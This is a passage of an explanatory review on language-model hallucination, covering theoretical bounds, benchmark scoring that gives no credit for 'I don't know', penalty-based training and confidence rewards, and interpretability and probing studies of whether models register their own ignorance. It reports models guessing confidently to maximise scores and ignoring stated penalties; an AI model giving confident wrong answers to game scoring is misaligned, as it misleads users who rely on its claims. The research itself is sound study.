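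Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four language models, two versions each of T5 and GPT-2, on invented biographies. Each biography gave a name, birth date, hometown, college, major, job title and employer. Hallucination again fell when more of the facts appeared repeatedly.

They also tried to miscalibrate the smallest T5 model on purpose by repeating 5% of its training examples ten times during the last third of training. The hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%, while accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same as before the change. Without the extra repetition, accuracy kept improving slowly but the hallucination rate stayed high.

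The 40% figure probably won't carry over to current chatbots. In the two GPT-2 models, which share their basic design with most chatbots, the same late repetition increased hallucination. Repeating examples at the start of training reduced it, but only by 8–10%. All four models are also tiny and old by current standards.

Miao and Kearns warn that the method may make a model bring up the repeated facts too often when it writes freely. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the model writing more about what it has memorised and less about everything else.

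Miao and Kearns treat Kalai and Vempala's theorem as a guide to the direction of the relationship but not its strength, because the strength varied a lot between models and datasets. Their test also isn't fully independent. They thank Kalai and Vempala for discussions, and the paper lists its reviewers as "A.K., OpenAI" and "S.S.V., Georgia Institute of Technology", which match Kalai's and Vempala's initials and employers.

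### What the theorem leaves out

The bound applies to base models, but nearly everyone uses post-trained models, so it can't predict a chatbot's hallucination rate. It is also hard to measure err_iiv for language in general, because that would require a list of all plausible falsehoods. Miao and Kearns chose to study singletons partly because researchers can count them and change their number.

Treating facts as arbitrary is also an idealisation. A birthday is close to random, but a person's name gives some clue to their nationality, and their profession to what they studied. A model that guesses from such clues will be right more often than the theorem allows. The singleton bound also assumes that each fact has only one wording and that training examples match the questions people ask. Kalai and colleagues expect error rates to be higher when these last two assumptions fail.

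The paper also acknowledges that the theorem counts a biography with one wrong date as an error, just like a biography with ten, and that it ignores context the model never receives. For example, if a user asks about phones and means landlines, an answer about mobile phones may be unhelpful without being false. Three of the paper's four authors work or worked at OpenAI, which has an interest in how people explain hallucination, but anyone can check the proof.

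### Is hallucination inevitable?

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) claims that no language model can be free of hallucination, whatever its design or training data. It defines hallucination as any difference between a model's answer and the output of a "ground truth" function, which gives the single correct answer to every question.

Their proof uses diagonalisation, a method that Georg Cantor developed to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. They number all possible models 0, 1, 2 and so on, and number all possible questions the same way. They then define the correct answer to question 0 as something other than model 0's answer, the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's, and so on, so every model is wrong at least once. If the correct answer to each question must instead differ from the answers of all the models up to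 that point in the list, model 5 is wrong on question 5 and every question after it.

The proof is valid, but it defines "truth" as whatever makes the models wrong, so we can't conclude anything from it about birthdays or court cases. Xu and colleagues also give more concrete examples, such as listing every string of a given length made from two characters. The list doubles with each extra character, so any model with realistic limits on its running time must eventually fail. This limit is real, but it has little to do with why a chatbot invents a citation.

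Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the proof but dispute its importance. A model can be wrong on infinitely many questions and still almost never be wrong in practice, if people hardly ever ask those questions. For example, a model could fail on every question longer than a million words, of which there are infinitely many, and most users wouldn't notice. Suzuki and colleagues prove that the probability of hallucination can be brought as close to zero as we like, given a suitable algorithm, enough good data and some prior knowledge of how long the questions are. The result doesn't give developers a way to get such data, but it shows that diagonalisation can't explain the error rates people see today.

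Other researchers have studied what a model must give up to avoid errors. In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) imagine a game in which an opponent secretly picks a "language", meaning any infinite set of strings, from a known list. The opponent reveals its strings one by one, and an algorithm must respond each time with a new string from the same language. They prove that for any list that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, some algorithm will eventually give only valid responses. This is surprising because earlier work had shown that no algorithm can always identify the opponent's language.

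The algorithm succeeds by choosing cautious answers. Suppose the language could be the whole numbers, the even numbers or the multiples of four, and the opponent has revealed 4, 8 and 12. Answering 16 is safe in all three cases, while answering 6 is a mistake if the language is the multiples of four. If the list of possible languages is infinite, the algorithm may have to keep narrowing its answers forever, and it can end up using only a small part of the language.

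Kleinberg and Mullainathan describe this as a tension between validity and breadth. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) study the same trade-off in *On the Limits of Language Generation*. Kalai and colleagues summarise the two papers as showing that, for many classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to cover the full range of valid output. However, the algorithm in this game cannot abstain, because it must produce a new string at every turn.

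Kalai and colleagues reject the claim that hallucination is inevitable for language models in general. They describe a simple system that uses a database of questions and answers and a calculator to answer questions such as the chemical symbol for gold or the sum of 3 and 8. It responds "I don't know" to everything else, so it never hallucinates. Xu and colleagues concede the point in principle, writing, "If an LLM never answers, then it will never hallucinate." They also accept that their main theorem doesn't cover models that can use outside sources of knowledge.

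Abstaining is also consistent with Kalai and colleagues' theorem. Suppose the model that had learned 600 of the 1,000 birthdays now writes "I don't know" about each of the other 400 people. All of its output is above the cut-off, compared with 60% of the training text, so δ rises from zero to 0.4. That cancels the 0.4 from the sorting mistakes, and the bound drops below zero. The model avoids falsehoods by no longer matching the training text, which pretraining discourages but post-training can allow.

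Hallucination can therefore fairly be called inevitable for calibrated base models faced with arbitrary facts, and for any system that must answer every question, but not for chatbots, which can decline. A system limited to a database and a calculator would be useless for most of what people ask, so the practical problem is to get a model to decline the questions it would get wrong without also declining too many it would get right. In a talk on the work by Kalai and colleagues, Vempala said that post-training could in principle eliminate hallucination, and blamed its failure to do so on tests that score "I don't know" no better than a wrong answer.

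## Why does a model guess instead of saying it does not know?

Most tests of language models award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. "I don't know" also earns nothing, so a model loses no points by guessing and sometimes gains one. Kalai and colleagues argue that this scoring is why hallucinations persist after post-training.

### Why abstaining never wins

Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday. If it answers "10 September", it has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so its expected score is 1/365 of a point. "I don't know" scores zero. Over 3,650 such questions, a model that guessed would score about 10 points and make about 3,640 false statements. It would still rank above an otherwise identical model that abstained.

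The general proof assumes that a question has a finite number of plausible answers and that at least one of them is right. Their chances of being right then add up to at least one, so some answer has a chance above zero, and giving it earns a higher expected score than abstaining. The proof doesn't depend on how the model works, so a model with a search tool still gains by guessing whenever its search fails.

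In mid-2025, Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four popular leaderboards to find out how common this kind of grading is. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The nine included GPQA (graduate-level science questions), SWE-bench (software bugs to fix) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from dozens of fields).

The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Its instructions allow 5 or 6 points for a "fair" reply that contains factual errors or hallucinations, but only 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score below a partly invented answer.

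Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and the lack of credit for "I don't know" matters more in some than in others. IFEval, for example, tests whether a model can follow instructions such as writing a summary without commas, where "I don't know" would hardly make sense. It matters more in SWE-bench, because an admission of failure could save a programmer from reviewing a bad fix. There are also exceptions outside the sample, such as a test of social bias that includes questions whose correct answer is that nobody can tell from the information given.

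### One comparison, two winners

OpenAI's results on SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions, show how much the scoring rule matters. Kalai and colleagues compare o4-mini, an older reasoning model, with a small GPT-5 model. The first three rows below are OpenAI's figures, and the scores are calculated from them.

| | Small GPT-5 model | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
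| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Points per 100 questions, no penalty | 22 | 24 |
| Points per 100 questions, 1 off for each wrong answer | −4 | −51 |
| Points per 100 questions, 3 off for each wrong answer | −56 | −201 |

o4-mini scores two points higher than the other model on accuracy, but 47 points lower when the scoring deducts one point for each wrong answer. Both models would have scored higher under either penalty by declining every question, which earns zero.

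For the *Nature* version of their paper, Kalai and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini and o4-mini again. GPT-5-mini again had lower accuracy, at 16.0% against 20.6%. When they added an instruction to always give a best guess, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%. Its accuracy had been lower only because it had declined to guess.

The share of questions the model answered rose by about 62 percentage points, but the share it got right rose by only about 6, so roughly nine in ten of the extra guesses were wrong.

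### Charging for wrong answers

As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose adding a confidence target, *t*, to the question itself, with instructions to answer only if the model is more than *t* confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points.

This penalty makes *t* the break-even point. If *q* is the probability that the model's answer is right, the expected score for answering is:

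*q* − (1 − *q*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*q* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

The result is positive if *q* is above *t*, negative if it is below, and zero if the two are equal. The table shows the expected score for answering at three levels of confidence, assuming the model's confidence is accurate.

| Target *t* | Penalty | 60% sure | 80% sure | 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
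| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

A model that is 80% sure should answer at the first two targets and abstain at the third. (The preprint gives the penalty for 0.75 as 2, which is a misprint. A penalty of 2 would make answering worthwhile above 67%.)

A test can create the same incentive by giving one point for a correct answer, *t* points for "I don't know", and none for a wrong answer. If *t* is 0.75, guessing gives a higher expected score than abstaining only when the guess has more than a 75% chance of being correct.

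India's engineering and medical entrance exams have penalised wrong answers, as did earlier versions of the American SAT. Hallucination researchers have also penalised them, but usually without telling the model. Kalai and colleagues call a test that states its scoring an "open rubric", and they want developers of established benchmarks such as SWE-bench to use open rubrics. They doubt that adding specialised hallucination tests would help, because results on those count for little beside results on the many tests that reward guessing.

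Stating the penalty for wrong answers also makes it easier to compare models fairly. A cautious model suits some purposes and a bold one suits others, so if the penalty is hidden, their ranking depends on a number neither model was given. When the penalty is stated, the same model can guess if wrong answers carry no penalty and hold back if the penalty is high. Kalai and colleagues call this ability behavioural calibration. A tester can check it by comparing right and wrong answers at different penalties, without asking the model how confident it is.

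### Four models and 4,326 questions

The *Nature* version adds an experiment on whether open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt a method that reduces hallucination. Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions.

In a simple consistency check, the model answers a question twice and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, it returns the first answer, and if they don't, it returns "I don't know". This should catch many arbitrary guesses, such as when a model gives three different birthdays for the same person.

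The researchers asked the questions both without scoring instructions and with stated penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. Each table cell gives the result for the model alone, then the result with the consistency check. The share of wrong answers is the accuracy minus the score with a one-point penalty.

| Model | Right, scoring not stated | Wrong, scoring not stated | Right, told to guess | Points per 100, one-point penalty stated |
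|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 71% → 73% | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 50% → 51% | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 49% → 51% | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 46% → 47% | 14 → 17 |

When the scoring was not stated, the check cut Gemini's wrong answers by about two-thirds but lowered its accuracy by ten points, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. When an open rubric stated the scoring, the check improved every model's score at every penalty.

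Abstaining is pointless when the penalty is zero, so for that case the researchers replaced the check with a prompt that asked the model to pick the better of its two answers. The gain in that column therefore shows that two attempts are better than one, not that the original check stops reducing accuracy.

Simply stating the penalty also helped. With one point off for each wrong answer, GPT-5 scored 5 points per 100 questions when the penalty wasn't stated and 18 when it was. Grok 4's score rose from 2 to 22. But the models still answered far too often. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have scored higher by abstaining from every question.

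The experiment shows that the choice of rubric can determine whether a safer method looks like an improvement. It doesn't show that developers would adopt the method or that models trained on open rubrics would hallucinate less. The check also requires at least three calls to the model for each question.

### When a stated penalty has no effect

In the *Nature* experiment, the models abstained more as the target rose, in all cases but one. But in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models the penalty for a wrong answer, and the models kept answering nearly every question at penalties from 0.1 to 100 points. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

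At a penalty of 10, answering raises the expected score only when confidence is above about 91%. GPT-5-mini's average stated confidence on Humanity's Last Exam was 67%, so by its own estimates it should have declined most questions. Wang and colleagues calculated that if a simple program had applied the break-even threshold for each penalty to the model's stated confidence, its average loss, adjusted for the size of the penalty, would have fallen from 0.537 to 0.087 across penalties of 10 and above. Instructing the model to use its confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

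*Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) found much the same with 11 leading models on GSM8K, GPQA and medical exam questions. With penalties of up to 100 points, the models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions, while their error rates stayed above 10%.

The type of question probably explains part of the disagreement. GPT-5-mini declined 63% of SimpleQA questions in the rerun for *Nature* with no mention of a penalty, yet it was among the models that Wang and colleagues found reluctant to abstain. SimpleQA asks for obscure facts, which a model either recalls or doesn't. A model can try to work out the answer to a mathematics or science problem, and a multiple-choice question supplies the possible answers.

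Google's Gemma 3 27B falls in between. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), it abstained more often when its instructions set a higher confidence threshold. Without a threshold, it was as likely to abstain as to answer when its confidence was about 39%. By the formula above, that is the right policy if the penalty for a wrong answer is about 0.63 points, which is far too low for medical or legal advice.

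### Rewards for guessing in training

Benchmark scores aren't training rewards, so a low score doesn't itself change a model's parameters. In response to this objection to the grading argument, Kalai and colleagues concede that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". But they claim that developers use the scores to choose training data, model designs and algorithms, so methods that encourage guessing tend to survive.

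That link is plausible but indirect. Mohamadi and colleagues point to a more direct one. When developers use reinforcement learning on problems that a program can check, the standard reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so the proof that abstaining never scores higher than guessing applies to training itself. Training on human preferences may add to the problem, since the reward can score "I don't know" as unhelpful.

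Pretraining severely penalizes a model for putting all its probability on one wrong date, and penalizes it less for spreading the probability over many dates. The model's probabilities therefore still reflect its doubt, even though the reader sees only one date. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* is thus only partly right when it traces guessing to pretraining, which it claims rewards right guesses and doesn't penalize wrong ones.

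Training with a right-or-wrong reward also removes the doubt in the probabilities a model gives its answers. Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 60% and another 40%, and these match their true chances of being right. If it samples its answers, it will be right 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. If it always gives the first answer, it will be right 60% of the time. The training therefore pushes the model's probability for the first answer towards 100%, even though that answer's chance of being right is still 60%.

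This may partly explain why GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy less well after reinforcement learning than before. Kalai and colleagues attribute such changes to post-training no longer minimising the penalty that keeps base models calibrated. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and this loss of calibration may not affect every kind of confidence. Wang and colleagues cite research from the same year in which models trained on human preferences often stated confidence levels better calibrated than their token probabilities.

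Supervised fine-tuning can also lead a model to make up facts. According to Kalai and colleagues, Zorik Gekhman and others found in 2024 that fine-tuning a model on facts that were new to it could reduce hallucinations at first but increase them later. This may be because such examples train the model to give confident answers that its existing knowledge doesn't support.

### Training with a penalty

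If right-or-wrong rewards cause guessing, changing them should reduce it. Mohamadi and colleagues trained small open models with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a fixed penalty for a wrong answer. On difficult competition mathematics, they compared models trained with different penalties:

- With no penalty, the model was wrong on 11.4% of problems and almost never abstained.
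- With a penalty of 1, it was wrong on 6.25% and still right on 87.6%, about one point less than before.
- With a penalty of 10, it was wrong on 2.75%, but it abstained on 34% and was right on only about 63%.

The mild penalty removed nearly half of the errors with little loss. The severe penalty is worthwhile only if errors are very harmful. If each wrong answer subtracts one point, the model trained with a penalty of 10 would score about 60 points per 100 problems, compared with 77 for the model trained with no penalty. In a separate experiment on logic puzzles, a model trained with a penalty of 20 abstained on every puzzle.

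Training a separate model for every level of risk would be impractical, so researchers have tried to train one model that follows whatever confidence target the user states. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure of an earlier attempt to a step in a common training algorithm. For each question, the algorithm samples a group of answers, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

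Suppose a group has four right answers and four wrong ones. With a penalty of 1, the rewards are 1 and −1, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the adjusted rewards are 1 and −1. With a penalty of 9, the rewards are 1 and −9, with an average of −4 and a standard deviation of 5, so the adjusted rewards are again 1 and −1. The size of the penalty affects the adjusted rewards only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and He and colleagues found that such groups were rare.

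They removed the division. Without it, the enormous penalties for targets near 100% would have dominated training, so they scaled down both the penalties and the rewards for right answers at high targets. Scaling both together leaves the break-even point unchanged. They applied the scaling gradually so that the model first learned to tell the targets apart.

Across eight benchmarks, raising the stated accuracy target from 10% to 90% then had the intended effect on a model with four billion parameters. Its abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of the answers it gave rose from about 68% to 81%, still about nine points below the 90% target.

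### Rewarding honest confidence

Another approach still has the model answer, but trains it to state how likely the answer is to be right. Mehul Damani et al. proposed this in 2025, and He et al. compared it with their own method. If the model states confidence *c*, a right answer scores 2*c* − *c*² points and a wrong answer loses *c*². A wrong answer therefore loses 0.81 points at 90% confidence but only 0.01 at 10%.

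If an answer has probability *q* of being right and the model states confidence *c*, the expected reward is 2*qc* − *c*², which is highest when *c* equals *q*. A model that is right 70% of the time earns an average of 0.49 points if it states 70% and about 0.43 if it states 95%. Stating less than 70% also lowers the average.

Neither method reduced accuracy by much. When the smaller models had to answer every question, their accuracy was 58.2% with standard training and 57.4% with either method. The larger models' accuracies were all within 0.3 points of one another.

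With the confidence method, someone other than the model has to decide when an answer is too doubtful to show. In the tests by He and colleagues, the model stated its confidence only in steps of ten percentage points, so a user could not set a finer cut-off. Kalai and colleagues don't accept the calibration error reported for Humanity's Last Exam as a measure of hallucination, because a calibrated model can still be wrong most of the time.

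### Would users and developers accept more abstention?

A chatbot that often declines to answer may lose users to one that always answers. Kate Soule, who directs technical product management for IBM's Granite models, says in IBM's *The hidden incentives driving AI hallucinations* that a model answering "I don't know" to everything would not be very useful. Storchan (2026) makes a stronger commercial case in *IA : le modèle économique de ChatGPT repose sur les hallucinations* ("AI: ChatGPT's business model rests on hallucinations"). He argues that changing the incentives would require companies to revise the promises behind AI's growth.

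Both of these are opinions, without data on how users react when a chatbot declines to answer. Their reaction probably depends on which questions it declines. Users lose nothing when a chatbot withholds a false answer, but the consistency check also removed right answers. The mathematics model trained with a penalty of 10 solved only about 63% of the problems, compared with about 89% for the model trained with no penalty.

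Open rubrics don't determine how cautious a chatbot should be by default. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question, so the developer has to choose one for them. The right threshold is higher for a question about a lift's load limit than for a pub quiz question.

Some developers have started to report errors separately. Kalai and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 for using a net score, which makes guessing worthwhile only above 50% confidence. In the published guidelines for its models, OpenAI ranks a wrong answer below no answer but doesn't specify by how much. Google, however, used plain accuracy on SimpleQA as a headline figure when it announced Gemini 3 in late 2025.

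How a company reports its results doesn't reveal what it rewards in training. The best net scores on AA-Omniscience have risen sharply since 2025, perhaps because developers have begun to penalise errors in training too, but better factual knowledge could also explain some of the rise.

### A penalty does not supply knowledge

A penalty gives a model a reason to abstain when it is unsure, but the model must still be able to tell which of its answers are doubtful. Results from He and colleagues show how much this ability can vary. Their larger model, with 30 billion parameters, fell short of the stated targets by an average of only 0.1 percentage points across all test questions combined, but by an average of 37 points on SimpleQA-Verified, a revised version of SimpleQA. The targets averaged only 45%.

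When this model had to answer every SimpleQA-Verified question, it got 8.3% right. He et al. suggest that errors on such tests more often reflect missing facts, which leaves less room to separate questions the model can answer from those it can't. But missing knowledge alone doesn't explain the result, since a model that knew almost nothing could meet any target by declining to answer almost every question.

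Even here, training with a reward that penalized errors according to the target reduced the model's average loss per question to 0.132 points, from 0.309 after standard training. The model learned to abstain more often, but it still answered many questions that it should have declined.

Kalai and colleagues argue that it can be easier for a model to identify a question it can't answer than to learn the answer. In their example, a small model that has learned no Māori can simply decline a question in Māori, while a model that has learned a little has to determine whether that is enough to answer. The second case is harder, and it is the usual one for a large model, which was trained on at least some text about most subjects.

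## Does a model register that it is guessing?

A model may give a wrong answer because it lacks the fact, or because it fails to use information it holds that points to the right answer. In the first case, it can avoid an error only by declining to answer. In the second, a better way of extracting the information could correct some wrong answers.

The simplest test is to ask the model whether an answer is true. In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and others showed models a question with a proposed answer and measured the probability each model gave to the word "True" as its verdict, a measure known as P(True). *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) reports that the models were fairly well calibrated when judging their own answers this way. Models also sometimes reject their own false claims when someone asks about them in a fresh session. P(True) is now a standard baseline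 for newer methods, which look either at how much a model's answers vary or at its internal states, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer.

### Measuring how much the answers vary

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* describes a method that needs no access to the model's internal states. It asks the same question ten times, groups the answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread over the groups. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other, which a second program or language model decides. If *p* is the share of answers in a group, the simplest version of the measure is:

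Semantic entropy = −Σ *p* × ln *p*

The sum runs over all the groups. Suppose a model gives ten answers to the question about Adam Kalai's birthday:

| Ten answers | Size of groups | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| All say 15 June, in different wordings | 10 | 0 |
| 15 June five times, 3 July three times, 1 January twice | 5, 3, 2 | 1.03 |
| Ten different dates | 1 each | 2.30 |

In the second row, the three groups contribute 0.35, 0.36 and 0.32. A measure based on exact wording would wrongly indicate that the model in the first row was uncertain of the date.

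The first row also shows that the method can't detect an error the model makes consistently. Kalai's birthday is in autumn, so all ten answers are wrong, but their semantic entropy is zero, just as it would be for ten right answers. A model that has picked up a common misconception from its training text may repeat it every time. The paper therefore claims to detect only the arbitrary errors that it calls confabulations.

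The method can also raise false alarms. When asked what year BSkyB launched its digital service, Llama 2 sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The grouping step treated these as different answers, although both were right.

The researchers tested six open models on five sets of questions and scored each detector by its AUROC, the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, against 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for the measure based on exact wording. All six models date from 2023, and P(True) seemed to improve with model size, so the gap may be smaller for current models.

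Varying answers reveal doubt, but they don't show whether anything inside the model responds to it before it writes.

### A default of declining, and what switches it off

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025) looked for such a response in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers broke the model's internal states down into features, patterns of activity that each correspond to a recognisable concept, such as a sport or an unfamiliar name. They then traced which features strengthened or suppressed one another.

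Michael Batkin is an invented person. When Haiku had to continue the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", as a base model would, it wrote "Pickleball". But when a user asked the chatbot version which sport he plays, it apologised and said it could find no record of him.

In the chatbot version, a group of features that the researchers labelled "can't answer" produced the apology. The user-assistant chat format alone activated these features, so declining appears to be the default. A second group, for unfamiliar names, increased their activation. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" group, and Haiku replied "Basketball".

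The researchers tested this account by changing the features directly. Boosting the "known answer" features in the Batkin question made Haiku name a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Weakening those features in the Jordan question sometimes produced replies such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

The same mechanism may explain a real hallucination. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku gave the title "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. But when asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher on the Anthropic team, it answered that it couldn't confidently name one.

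The "known answer" features were inactive for Batson but weakly active for Karpathy. When the researchers suppressed them strongly enough in the Karpathy question, Haiku declined to answer. They think Haiku recognised Karpathy's name, which switched off its default of declining even though it couldn't recall any of his papers. Once it began to answer, a famous paper from his field was a reasonable guess.

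If this is right, the model registers whether a name is familiar, which only roughly indicates whether it has the particular fact. That would fit Fan and colleagues' finding that models hallucinated more about obscure artworks and papers than about invented ones. A half-familiar name may switch off the model's default of declining to answer, which an invented name leaves in place.

The researchers acknowledge that this account is incomplete. Activating the unfamiliar-name features in the Jordan question did not make Haiku decline. To get clear effects, the researchers also had to change the features by much more than their normal range. The evidence comes from a handful of prompts to one model, which is now old.

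### Steering other models

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had already found similar features in Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an item as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got everything wrong.

Some features were active almost only on known items, and others almost only on unknown ones. In the smaller Gemma model, one feature for unknown items responded to "Michael Joordan", the film "20 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine". The features for unknown items were also more active on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

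The researchers then steered the smaller Gemma model, which means adding a feature to its internal states while it reads a question. They used 100 questions about unknown items:

- Adding the feature for unknown items made the model decline almost every question.
- Adding the feature for known items made it decline only slightly less often than usual.
- Removing the feature for unknown items from the model's weights made it decline far less often.

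Steering also made the model decline a question about a famous basketball player and invent an answer about a fictitious one, Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in the larger models. As in the Anthropic experiments, the interventions were strong. The added signal was about twice the size of the internal state it was added to. The results show that these features can control whether the model declines, but not how much they influence this at their normal strength.

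The feature for unknown items also seems to affect recall. To answer a question about a person, Gemma uses components called attention heads to carry facts from the person's name to the point where the answer begins. Adding the feature reduced these heads' attention to the name, even when the person was famous. The feature may therefore stop the model from retrieving a fact, as well as signal that one is missing.

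None of this guarantees that the model will admit ignorance when asked. Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma, as a yes-or-no question, whether it was sure it knew a particular film or player. It leaned towards "yes" even for unknown items.

### Reading right and wrong from internal states

Researchers can also look for a signal by training a probe. They collect a model's internal states while it answers questions, mark each answer right or wrong, and train a small classifier to predict the mark from the internal state, without changing the model.

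Orgad and colleagues trained probes on four small open models and ten datasets. Their probes worked best on the tokens that contain the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For Mistral-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, they compared several detectors:

| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probe on the answer itself | 0.85 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 |
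| Best measure based on token probabilities | 0.75 |
| Best version of P(True) | 0.74 |
| Probe on the last token of the reply | 0.71 |

In the second row, the probe is applied at the end of the question, before the model has written anything. It must therefore be detecting something about the question, such as how likely the model is to get it right, rather than whether a particular answer is true.

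Probes also did poorly on unfamiliar kinds of questions. A probe trained on one dataset and tested on another rarely did better than a measure based on token probabilities alone. The exceptions were mainly datasets that required similar skills, such as recalling facts about films and answering trivia questions. A probe trained on trivia therefore might not catch errors in arithmetic. In the semantic entropy study, a detector trained on internal states averaged 0.687 and also got worse on new datasets.

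Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each trivia question to find out which errors can be detected from a model's internal states. Probes of those states could identify questions that drew more than ten different answers, with an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.90. For questions where the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time, the AUROC was only 0.59 to 0.67. Scattered guessing was therefore much easier to detect from the internal states than a consistently repeated mistake, which is also the kind of error that semantic entropy misses.

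Even so, the probes sometimes picked out right answers that the model seldom gave. When the researchers used a probe to choose among the 30 answers, accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points in some groups of questions, including groups where the model usually gave a wrong answer.

### Facts a model can recognise but not produce

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested this gap more carefully in *Inside-Out*. They put about 1,700 questions to three open models with seven to nine billion parameters each. The questions were about people's spouses, product manufacturers, musicians' record labels and book authors. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers and added the right one if it was missing.

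They pair every right answer with every wrong one and measure knowledge as the share of pairs in which a scoring method ranks the right answer higher. A model has "hidden knowledge" if a method that reads its internal states ranks the answers better than any method based on its token probabilities.

One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, which makes the question confusing. Gemma 2 9B produced "Volvo" among its answers but never "Volvo Buses", the answer in the dataset. With two right answers and four wrong ones, there were eight pairs to rank:

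| Scoring method | Top answer | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of writing the answer | BMW | 3 of 8 |
| The same, adjusted for length | BMW | 2 of 8 |
| P(True) | BMW Group and Volvo Buses, tied | 5 of 8 |
| Probe | Volvo Buses | 8 of 8 |

Gekhman and colleagues count the last row as perfect knowledge because the probe ranked both right answers above all the wrong ones. But it gave "Volvo Buses" only a 46.5% chance of being right and "Volvo" 8%, so it rated both as more likely wrong than right. A random ordering of these six answers would put the two right ones on top one time in 15, so luck could explain some individual cases.

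It is unlikely to explain the overall pattern. The probe ranked answers better than the other methods did for all three models and all four types of question, by 40% on average. The advantage was 57% for Gemma but 14% for Llama, mainly because P(True) worked well on Llama. For about 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never gave that answer in 1,000 attempts.

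These results also give a rough idea of how often the models lack knowledge and how often they have it but don't use it. When the models wrote the most likely token at each step, they answered 21% of the questions correctly. When the list of candidates always included the right answer, the probe ranked a right answer first on 32%. So out of every 100 questions, the models got about 79 wrong. The probe could identify the right answer to at least 11 of those and couldn't for at least 47.

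Both kinds of failure therefore occur, but for obscure facts like these, missing knowledge seems more common. A better probe might recover more knowledge. The balance could also differ in today's much larger models, which Gekhman and colleagues could not test because doing so required too much computing power.

Unused knowledge is also hard to exploit. When the probe had to choose from the answers the models had produced, accuracy rose only from 21.2% to 23.7%, because many of the right answers it would have chosen were not among them.

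### Does a readable signal amount to knowledge?

A probe can be accurate without showing that the model encodes the fact. If a model has no information about who someone's husband is, a probe can label all its answers "wrong" and be right nearly every time. Gekhman and colleagues make this point about earlier studies, which mostly judged statements one at a time. Ranking different answers to the same question is a stricter test, because general uncertainty about the question applies equally to every answer and can't help rank them.

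Their own probe might still have learned to recognise typical answers rather than true ones, because its examples of right answers were mostly the model's most likely answers, while its wrong examples came from more random sampling. But an answer that never appears in 1,000 attempts isn't typical, so this can't easily explain why the probe ranked such answers first.

Other signals seem to track something broader than the model's own knowledge. Ferrando and colleagues found a feature in an earlier Gemma model that predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, the feature was most active on passages about undisclosed information, such as a news report saying the cause of a fire was still under investigation. It may represent the general idea of something being unknown, which helps predict errors but doesn't check whether the model knows a particular fact.

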